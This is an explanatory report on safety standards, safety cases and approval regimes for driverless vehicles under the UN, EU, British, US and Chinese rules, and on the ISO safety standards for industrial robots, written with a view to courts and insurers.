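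A fire scene hidden by smoke may have been in Area 3, the category for unknown hazardous scenarios, for Zoox until June 2026. Waymo's flooded road differed because the software had detected the water. In court, a company may find it easier to defend a failure to foresee a hazard than a poor response to one it had foreseen, though the cyclist's lawyer would ask how thoroughly the company had looked for hazards.

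ISO 21448 also covers the motorway braking example, but there the emergency braking system brakes because it mistakes something harmless, perhaps a metal sign, for an obstacle, not because anything is broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains how the standard sets a limit. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 200,000 such collisions, the average is one in 3 million kilometres, and the system must not brake wrongly more often than that. The limit is strict, since many false stops cause no collision. But it covers only false braking, and a developer can meet it by making the system slower to brake for anything, including people. A court or insurer should therefore ask for the rate of missed obstacles as well as the rate of false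 stops.

### Documents for machine learning and automated driving

ISO has published two newer documents on machine learning and self-driving vehicles. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals mainly with machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the parts of the system that use AI. It describes properties that a company can use to support a claim that the vehicle is safe, but it does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

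ISO's draft of August 2024 has chapters on measurements and thresholds, system architecture, and data. A lawyer might request records on these subjects after an accident like the Zoox one. A developer that followed the document should have records of what it required of the training data, which would show whether anyone had considered smoke. The future of ISO/PAS 8800 is unclear because ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 but lists both revision projects as abandoned.

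ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), is a technical specification that gives guidance on showing that an automated driving system (ADS) at Level 3 or 4 is safe. It covers design, testing and the period after the vehicle goes into service, with some advice on security. It does not apply to any ADS that was already in operation or under development when it was published. The large robotaxi companies started years earlier, so they could argue that it does not cover their systems. ISO has started work on a new version.

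*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and proposes using ISO/TS 5083 with UL 4600 to fill the gap.

### UL 4600 and the parts of a safety case

UL 4600 is a US standard for products that operate without human supervision. It requires a company to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for a driverless taxi, for example, needs both evidence, such as test results and hazard ratings, and an explanation of why that evidence, taken together, shows that the taxi is acceptably safe on the roads where it will operate.

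UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the standard's third edition, which added trucks. The document history for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* shows nothing later. The standard lists topics that a company's safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL classifies these topics as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or "pitfalls", which are warnings about likely mistakes. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so covering every topic does not prove that a vehicle is safe.

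A claim is a statement that the company wants others to accept, such as "the taxi can stop in time". Evidence supports the claim, and the argument explains why it does. Adelard, a safety consultancy, counts assumptions as one kind of evidence, but it helps to list them separately because the company relies on them without having shown that they are true. A defeater is a reason the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. A safety performance indicator is a measurement from vehicles in service that the company compares with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to reconsider the claim.

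*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that most safety case arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim more probable but doesn't prove it. Someone can therefore accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion.

### A fragment: yielding to pedestrians at night

The table shows a small part of a safety case for the taxi in the cyclist example. All the figures are invented, and a real safety case would contain hundreds of such claims.

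| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the taxi yields to pedestrians at night. |
| Argument | The taxi will yield if it detects the pedestrian in time and then stops. At 35 mph it needs about 28 metres to stop. |
| Evidence on detection | In 20,000 night-time encounters, the taxis detected the pedestrian at least 40 metres away in all but 10. |
| Evidence on braking | In 500 tests on a track, the taxi always stopped within 30 metres of detecting a dummy. |
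| Assumption | The 20,000 encounters include every pedestrian who came near the taxis' path on those nights. |
| Safety performance indicator | Hard braking for pedestrians stays below two events per 10,000 miles driven at night. |

The failure rate of 1 in 2,000, which makes the case look strong, could be too low if an analyst found the encounters by searching the taxis' object lists for the word "pedestrian". Those lists would omit anyone the perception model never recognised, so the analyst would not have counted them. If the model missed 100 people, there were 110 failures instead of 10, and the rate is about 1 in 180.

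The braking tests are still accurate, but the taxi cannot brake for someone it has not detected. The performance indicator would not reveal the problem either, because the taxi does not brake hard for people it misses. A model that missed more pedestrians could even score better on it. A useful indicator would need data from outside the model, such as public complaints or staff reviews of the raw video.

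A reviewer could have written the defeater in one line: "The count may leave out pedestrians whom the model missed." To answer it, the company could ask people to watch the raw recordings from a random sample of night journeys and count the pedestrians. If their count matched the analyst's, the safety case would be stronger. Otherwise, the company would have to improve the model or keep the taxis off the streets where it misses people.

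The company would also need a claim that the taxi does not brake for pedestrians who are not there. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* treats this "ghost braking" as a separate hazard and notes that it can be fatal.

### Who checks the safety case

The company that wants to put an automated taxi on the road usually writes the safety case, and it starts from the conclusion that the taxi is safe. People who start from a conclusion tend to notice evidence that supports it and stop looking once they have enough, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The company also chooses the tests and the thresholds. If someone later sues, the company may use the safety case in its defence, so it has a further reason to make the case sound convincing.

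The best-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, and an independent adviser had signed off the work without checking it properly.

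Independent assessment is nevertheless one of the two main answers to this criticism. UL 4600 provides for both a review by the company and one by an independent assessor. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the second edition renamed the company's review from "self-audit" to "self-assessment", which avoids suggesting that an outsider did it. The Nimrod case shows that formal independence is not enough. An assessor also needs time, access to the raw data, and the ability to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

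The other answer is to require a safety case's authors to list defeaters and respond to each one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* takes this approach from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who saw testing an argument as a way to strengthen it. There is some evidence that repeated challenge finds omissions. Stolte and colleagues went through their hazard analysis several times with experts from different companies, and they added the goal of keeping the anti-lock brakes working only in a later round. They still warned that relying on expert knowledge alone could miss scenarios. Their reviewers also belonged to the project, so this is weak evidence of how well an outside assessor would do. There is little published evidence that either remedy reduces accidents.

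Companies also have a legal reason not to write down their doubts. Shinde and colleagues stress that a gap between the fallback claimed in a design and the one supported by tests is routine early in testing and is not in itself a sign of a defect. But a lawyer for someone hurt by the vehicle might well present a record of that gap to a jury as proof that the company knew of a defect. A company that expects this may record fewer doubts or settle them in conversation. An insurer deciding whether to cover a fleet should therefore be wary of a safety case with no open questions, and ask to see the assessor's objections and what the company changed in response.

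## Who decides that a driverless vehicle may be used

Governments disagree about whether anyone outside the manufacturer should examine a driverless vehicle before it goes into service. In the European Union, a public authority assesses each vehicle type and grants or refuses type approval before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator acts later if it finds a problem. After an accident, a court or insurer can obtain a file that an outsider has reviewed if the vehicle was type-approved, but may have only the company's own papers if it was self-certified.

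On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted two regulations meant to work in both systems.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26

WP.29 wrote two regulations because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members, including the EU countries, Britain and Japan, recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement, which leaves each country to choose its own system. The United States and China have joined only the 1998 agreement. Canada's representative described the idea as having the same technical requirements under both treaties, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

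The automated driving system (ADS) must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and must be free from unreasonable safety risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports. This benchmark is stricter than average human driving, which includes accidents by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. British courts already compare motorists with "a competent and careful driver" in careless driving cases.

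The more specific requirements are also stated in words rather than numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft from early 2026, quotes a rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If the ADS cannot avoid a collision, it must try to make the collision less severe. The draft gave no reaction time, braking distance or acceptable number of collisions. Drafting continued until the vote, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists late changes to the fallback and data recording requirements. But the general approach stayed the same. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative had told WP.29 in March that the regulations depended more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict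 pass/fail tests.

Requirements written in words need definitions that can be hard to settle. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some delegates asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things an ADS may have to deal with. The group postponed the proposal until after the vote.

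### How an approval would work

Suppose the taxi that hit the cyclist had needed approval under Regulation 185. Its manufacturer would begin by describing the operational design domain (ODD), including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other road users the taxi would meet. If the description included city junctions with cyclists, the manufacturer would have to show that the taxi could turn right safely at these junctions.

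The approval authority would then look at the company itself. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service, and the system must undergo regular internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, and whether that person reports to the manager who set the release date. The answer could be as useful to the cyclist's lawyer as any test result, because the company had updated the taxi's software the day before the accident.

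The safety case comes next, with evidence from simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of speed and angle between a taxi and a cyclist, but the results are reliable only if the simulated sensors detect what real ones would. Manufacturers must therefore show how far their simulations can be trusted. Track tests use the real vehicle in a few planned situations. Driving on public roads exposes it to unplanned situations, though seldom the most dangerous ones. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, notes that no single method is enough. Sidley adds that the authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if it finds the evidence unconvincing.

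SAE International proposed in April 2026 that the manufacturer should have to find the root cause of any collision involving the automated driving system (ADS) before approval, whether during its own road tests or the authority's checks. If the ADS had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show that the final version dealt with the cause. The proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would produce unusually good evidence for a court. For example, a court could learn from a report on an earlier collision with a cyclist what the company knew and what it changed.

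After approval, the manufacturer must carry out in-service monitoring, which means watching how the ADS performs and investigating and reporting safety occurrences. It must also fit a data recorder to the vehicle. The drafters disagreed about one entry in the regulations' list of reportable occurrences. The draft gave "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the driving requirements. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete the example because the ADS does not cause every collision and cannot avoid some, as when a person steps out from behind an obstruction. This is a fair point, since a driverless taxi hit from behind at a red light has not failed. But if a manufacturer classes a collision as a failure only when it accepts that the ADS was to blame, the report will contain the company's opinion on a question that a court may have to decide.

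### Who is responsible for an approval

Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can obtain approval in one country and sell in other countries that apply the same regulation. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether certain powers that Regulation 185 gives to approval authorities would extend to authorities in countries that only accept another country's approval. The British representative answered that only the authority that granted the approval would have those powers. The agreement lets a country stop the sale of vehicles that do not match their approved type, but it would be hard to challenge a bad driving decision this way if every vehicle of the type had the same software and would have made the same decision.

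Another problem arises when one firm builds the car and another supplies the automated driving system (ADS). Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested ways to approve an ADS separately, as authorities already do for parts such as tyres and lamps. A developer that sells to several carmakers would then not need a full assessment for each model. The British paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also lists drawbacks. The requirements are hard to split between a car and its driving software, the firms may withhold information from each other, and it may be unclear who is legally responsible. An injured cyclist would face the last two problems directly, because each firm would point to the other's part of the approval.

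### What is in force

No company has to follow GTR 26 unless a country puts it into national law. Twelve members, including the EU, China and the United States, established it by consensus, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Each country that voted for it should now begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. If a country concludes that it cannot, it gives WP.29 written reasons, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. Countries may also set stricter rules.

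Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. The United Nations notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the text on 30 July 2026, which began a six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the roughly 60 members object, which looks unlikely after the support the rules received in June. No manufacturer can therefore have relied on a Regulation 185 approval for a vehicle involved in an accident in 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

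Authorities will also need help applying such general requirements consistently. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, wrote a guidance document on matters such as what evidence to accept and how to structure a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that GRVA submitted the document for WP.29's session of 16–20 November 2026 and that a formal version is planned for March 2027.

GRVA has also begun work on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Several proposals concern failures like those described earlier. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, want the ADS to stop the car safely instead of handing control to someone who is not ready. Britain has asked what an ADS should do when expected help from remote staff does not arrive, which may be what happened to the taxis in Wuhan.

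### Four systems of permission

The table compares who examines a driverless vehicle in four places and how permission can end.

| Place | Who examines it | What they examine, and when | How permission can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority | The company's safety management, documents and tests, before sale | The authority withdraws approval, or regulators order a recall |
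| Great Britain | The approval agency and the transport minister | Technical compliance, and whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, before use | The minister suspends or withdraws authorisation |
| United States | The manufacturer, plus state agencies in some states | Compliance with federal equipment standards before sale, and state permit conditions before use | NHTSA orders a recall, or a state suspends a permit |
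| China | The industry ministry and local authorities | The vehicle type before sale, and the service before it runs on local roads | The ministry or local authorities suspend permission |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's procedures and technical requirements for approving the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Approval in one member state is valid in all of them, but each country still decides where driverless vehicles may operate and on what terms. A robotaxi company therefore needs both an approved vehicle and permission to run a service. National authorities can order corrective action or a recall if a vehicle is unsafe, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the approval rules.

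Britain also decides who will be answerable for the driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport minister can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally and a company, its "authorised self-driving entity", accepts responsibility for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. This should make it easier for the cyclist to work out which firm did which job. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation and fine the company. The company also commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information, so a prosecution much like that of Cruise for a false report would be possible in Britain.

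The Act also requires the minister to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second, for example by attracting passengers who would otherwise have taken a train. Gardner wrote in July 2026 that Britain still needed secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licences and monitoring. He expects the UN rules to be central to the technical requirements.

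### The United States: federal standards and state permits

American federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags, and none sets requirements for an ADS. A company that fits driving software to an ordinary car can therefore put it on the road without any federal official assessing how it drives. The standards are a bigger obstacle for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, because regulators wrote some of them assuming a human driver. NHTSA has studied how 81 of the standards apply to such designs and asked for public comment on the results in its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

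A manufacturer whose design does not meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption, and the main kind for commercial use covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox at first relied instead on self-certification, which let it judge its own compliance. In 2022 it declared that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the standards. NHTSA began investigating that declaration in 2023 and closed the investigation more than two years later, in August 2025. It granted an exemption that let Zoox demonstrate the vehicles on public roads, and Zoox had to withdraw its statements that they complied.

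NHTSA's usual remedy for an unsafe vehicle is a recall, but states can stop a service more quickly. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits before the company filed its recall. Since July 2026, a state law has also let police issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices create a record outside the company, which a lawyer could use to show that the company knew of a recurring fault.

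Congress is considering how to divide this work between the federal government and the states. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is intended to replace differing state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley. Manufacturers would benefit from one set of rules. But if the final text took away California's power to suspend a permit, NHTSA would need its own power to stop a dangerous service about as quickly.

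NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026, due to run for a year, and plans to release the guidance in chapters. Possible topics include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance, road works and dealing with emergency crews. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" put GTR 26 into its own regulations, but expects it to influence American regulators and manufacturers. A company that follows the UN rules to sell abroad could also cite them in an American court, and one that ignored them might have to explain why.

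### China's national standard

China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the country had based its new national standard on the UN draft but made it more detailed. The standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the government published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It requires, for example, that a Level 3 ADS be able to change lanes as part of bringing the car to a safe stop if the human does not take over. If a car stopped in a fast lane, a court could fairly easily use a recording to check whether the ADS met this requirement.

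In China, vehicles need approval, and local authorities also decide which robotaxi services can run. After Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, Chinese officials suspended new Level 4 licences, including for companies whose cars had not stopped there, which shows how broadly they can use the power to withhold permission.

### The missing pass mark

Regulators had good reasons to avoid numerical requirements. A limit that suited a slow shuttle on a business park would make little sense for a lorry on a motorway. Developers can also tune software to pass a fixed test, so a car that performs well at the test crossing may still hit someone at another. The technology changes faster than UN regulations do. Some companies now use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single learned model performs the whole driving task, from recognising objects to deciding what to do. A rule that set a score for recognising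 objects might not fit such a system.

Two industry associations, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for suppliers, told WP.29 that the safety case approach keeps safety high while leaving room for innovation. Their members stand to benefit from flexible rules, but some public officials also prefer this approach. AAMVA (2026), which represents the heads of American state vehicle agencies, supported the draft's emphasis on performance instead of prescriptive requirements.

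Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. American law treats such inconsistency as a serious flaw in a safety standard, because it requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that an airbag standard failed this requirement because the test dummy was so loosely specified that different laboratories could get different results. A "competent and careful" standard would probably fail it too. A British paper from September 2026 also found requirements in UN Regulation 185 with no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions with no matching requirement. Manufacturers can choose where to apply, so they have a reason to look for the least demanding authority. The guidance document and a new series of workshops for authorities should make decisions more consistent, but neither will set a threshold.

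An older UN regulation shows what a numerical requirement looks like. Regulation No. 157, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If a slower vehicle cuts in front after being visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the system to respond and assumes that it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed difference of 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. An expert who has the recorded speeds and distances can work out whether the system should have avoided the crash, and so can the expert on the other side. But the formula deals with one manoeuvre on one kind of road. City driving would need a great many more,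 including one for a taxi turning right across a cyclist's path.

The EU came closer to setting an overall pass mark. A footnote in its 2022 regulation, as first issued, suggested one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion, though manufacturers could justify another. A fleet of 4,000 taxis driving a combined 23 million hours a year could have about two deaths a year and still meet it. An insurer could use that figure as a rough ceiling for fatal claims, but not to estimate the number of non-fatal injuries such as broken hips, which are much more common. The figure also wouldn't help a judge decide whether a taxi should have avoided a particular cyclist.

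Courts will probably manage better than insurers without a number, because judges often decide without a formula what a careful driver would have done. The cyclist's lawyer could argue that a competent and careful driver looks for bicycles before turning right, and ask whether the company had tested for this and what the authority thought of the evidence. End-to-end systems would make the case harder to prove. Japan has warned GRVA that these systems' decisions are difficult to trace, reproduce and explain after an accident. A lawyer could still show that the taxi drove badly, but might be unable to show why, or whether the company could have prevented it.

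An insurer needs to know how often the taxis will crash and what the crashes will cost, but it learns from an approval only whether they may be used. Two fleets with the same approval could have very different claims records, and the insurer could not see the difference in their certificates. Approval also becomes a weaker guide as the software changes. The Netherlands presented GRVA's group on artificial intelligence with a proposal to regulate AI through a company's management procedures, which would avoid re-approval each time a model changed. Companies could then correct faults quickly, but a taxi could also drive under an approval based on tests of a model it no longer used.

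Measurements from vehicles in service may be more useful to insurers than a pass mark. The European Commission has tested whether simple measures can separate crashes from normal driving, using American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the calculated time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but the recordings are of human drivers. A robotaxi that keeps a long distance from the car ahead could appear safe on these measures and still fail to detect cyclists, so the measures would need checking against automated vehicles' own crashes before insurers used them to set prices.

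*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the regulations as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology. The monitoring reports could eventually supply the crash rates that approval does not include. But manufacturers will send those reports to the authorities, so an insurer may still have to make access to the data a condition of cover.

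## Safety standards and certification for industrial robots

In the European Union and the United States, a factory can normally start up a new robot cell without a public authority examining it. The firms that built the cell decide whether it is safe enough, usually by following standards their industry helped write. After an accident, a court will therefore want to know which firm had to assess which part of the cell. ISO revised the main standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot maker and Part 2 is for the integrator.

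### The arm and the finished installation

A certificate under Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers only the robot arm and its controller. The maker cannot certify that the arm will be safe in use, because the same arm may hold a sponge in one factory and a circular saw in another. The maker can show that the controller keeps to a speed limit and that the stop circuit works, and can measure how long the arm takes to stop with a given load. But it doesn't know where the safety fence will stand or who will go through the gate.

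Part 2 covers what the 2025 edition calls the robot application. According to IDEC, a supplier of safety components, this includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program. In the case of the technician whose shoulder the arm broke, the integrator therefore had to assess the program that resumed the cycle when the sensor read clear, as part of the machine. If the employer had rewritten that program after the assessment, the machine was no longer exactly the one the integrator had assessed.

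EU law divides the work the same way. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the annexes to the EU's machinery rules, which provide for two kinds of declaration. A robot arm sold on its own comes with a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. A finished cell needs a declaration of conformity, in which the integrator takes responsibility for the whole installation.

| Firm | What it assesses | Main standard | What it hands over in the EU |
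|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm and its controller | ISO 10218-1 | Declaration of incorporation, assembly instructions |
| Integrator | The whole installation, including the task program | ISO 10218-2 | Declaration of conformity, user manual |
| Employer | Daily use, maintenance and later changes | Part 3 of the US standard; no ISO equivalent | – |

The integrator's manual has to explain the whole cell, its intended use and its limits, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. If the manual told technicians to lock off the power before cleaning the sensor, the integrator will cite that page in its defence. But machine safety standards rank safer design first among the ways of reducing risk, then guards and protective devices, and warnings last. The technician's lawyer can therefore make a good argument that an integrator who could have made the gate hold the arm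 still should not have relied on a warning in the manual.

The United States adopted both parts in full in *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025), published by A3, the robot industry's trade association. A3 then added a third part for employers, which covers the safe operation of robot cells and the employer's own risk assessment. American and Canadian experts wrote it because ISO standards do not address users, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. The standard is not compulsory, and OSHA has no rule specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking off power. But an inspector or a lawyer can use the standard as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

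ISO 10218 excludes medical robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. An arm that hands coffee to customers is therefore outside the standard, even if a factory uses the same model to pack boxes.

### Risk assessment and safety functions

An integrator starts by listing everything people will do in or near the cell, including cleaning, clearing jams and finding faults. For each task, it works out how the robot could hurt someone and how serious the risk is. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has a method similar to the hazard ratings in ISO 26262. The integrator judges whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. These judgments determine the required performance level, from "a" (least demanding) to "e" (most demanding).

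For the technician cleaning the sensor, severity is high because an arm that loads castings can cause permanent injury. Exposure is low if he cleans the sensor once a month, and he has little chance of avoiding an arm that starts without warning. That combination gives level d. Daily cleaning would raise it to level e. As with vehicles, one disputed answer moves the result by a step, and the integrator has to guess how often people will enter a cell that nobody has used yet.

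The integrator then chooses safety functions, whose failure would directly raise the risk. Opening the gate, for example, should stop the arm and keep it stopped until someone presses a reset button outside the fence. In manual mode, the arm should move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the person holds a special switch. Machine Design notes that the new Part 2 explicitly sets out many more of these functions than the old edition did, so an integrator can no longer easily argue in court that the standard left a particular function to its judgement.

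A well-designed cell keeps these functions separate from the task program. When the gate opens, a separate safety controller, or a protected part of the robot's own controller, prevents the arm from moving, whatever the task program commands. A mistake in the task program may then spoil castings, but it should not hurt anyone. In the technician's case, an expert would therefore examine the gate first and then the program that restarted the cycle. If the gate had no safety function, the integrator's risk assessment was probably at fault. If it had one that did not work, the expert would next ask how reliable it should have been.

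### Performance levels

ISO 13849 expresses that reliability as the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would stop the safety function from protecting someone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | Below 0.1 |

The previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d with a "category 3" design, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm. Category 3 means that no single fault can disable the function, which in practice usually requires two channels that check each other. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. Class I robots are weaker and slower, and most industrial robots are in Class II and must meet stricter requirements, according to IDEC. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the US standards institute ANSI, mentions a test of the maximum force that a Class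 I robot can exert.

A factory with 100 cells, each running 6,000 hours a year with a gate function that only just meets level d, would have a dangerous failure about once every 20 months. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to go through the gate before a check reveals the fault. Engineers can calculate such a rate because manufacturers have measured how switches, relays and valves wear out. The calculation combines the failure rates of the parts with the share of faults that the system detects in time.

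The same calculation makes little sense for a programming error, because the failure rate can depend as much on technicians' habits as on the program. Suppose the gate function contains the "or" for "and" mistake from the earlier example, so that the arm may restart as soon as the optical sensor clears. If a technician cleans the sensor once a month with the power on, the function fails 12 times in 6,000 hours. That is 2,000 failures per million hours, or 2,000 times the limit for level d. In a factory where technicians always lock off the power first, the same program never fails dangerously.

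ISO 13849 addresses software failure as ISO 26262 does, by regulating how people develop the software. An integrator that claims performance level d for a gate function should therefore be able to produce a failure-rate calculation for the hardware and separate development records for the software. The calculation does not cover the software, so a lawyer examining the program would also need the development records.

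### Collaborative applications and separation distance

When a robot works without a fence, other safety functions have to protect the people who share its space. ISO published rules for this in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated them, along with guidance on grippers and manual loading, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. The rules now have a higher status, because a technical specification ranks below a full standard.

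ISO/TS 15066 described four methods for protecting people who share a workspace with a robot arm. In the first, the arm stops when a person enters its space and stays still until the person leaves. Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025) reports that the US edition now calls this a standstill instead of a stop. In the second, a person guides the arm by hand. The third limits the arm's force so that a collision stays below set limits for each part of the body. The integrator has to check this with the actual tool, because a sharp edge concentrates the force. In the fourth, sensors track the person and stop the arm before the two meet.

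The last method depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the arm must begin to react. In the simplified form of the ISO/TS 15066 formula, which assumes constant speeds, the distance is

*S* = *H* × (*t* + *s*) + *R* × *t* + *B* + *A*

Here *H* is the speed of the person and *R* is the speed of the robot towards the person. The reaction time *t* runs from detection until the brakes begin to act, and *s* is the time the arm then needs to stop. *B* is the distance the arm travels while braking. *A* combines three allowances, one for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it and two for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. Designers of new cells should take these allowances from the 2025 edition.

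In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1.0 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.20 metres. The last column shows the result if a software change adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time.

| Part of the distance | Original software | With 0.2 s of extra delay |
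|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | **1.09 m** | **1.61 m** |

The delay adds 52 centimetres because the person and the robot both keep moving during it. If the integrator set the scanner to react at 1.09 metres and nobody changed the setting after the update, a person could reach the arm while it was still moving. Nothing would appear broken, because the scanner would still detect the person and the arm would still stop as programmed.

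The safety distance must be based on the longest delay that can occur. A controller that usually reacts in 0.1 seconds but takes 0.3 when it is busy always needs the distance calculated for 0.3 seconds. The stopping time also changes with the load, so an employer who fits a heavier gripper may need to move the boundary. After an accident, an expert can check the distance by timing a few trial stops, which makes this one of the easier software problems to prove.

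The formula works only if the sensor detects everyone who approaches. Engineers can test a laser scanner fairly thoroughly, because it reacts to any object of sufficient size. A camera system trained to recognise people is harder to test, since it may miss someone who is crouching or carrying a box. EU law has begun to treat some such systems separately.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The first published text gave the date as 14 January, and the EU corrected it a few days later, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the testing company Intertek, stresses that the AI law the EU passed in July 2026 did not postpone the regulation.

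Before proposing the reform, the European Commission identified several gaps in the old directive, including its coverage of robots that work beside people, machines connected to networks, and software updates that change a machine's behaviour after sale. The Commission also doubted that a manufacturer could fully assess the risks of a machine-learning application before selling it.

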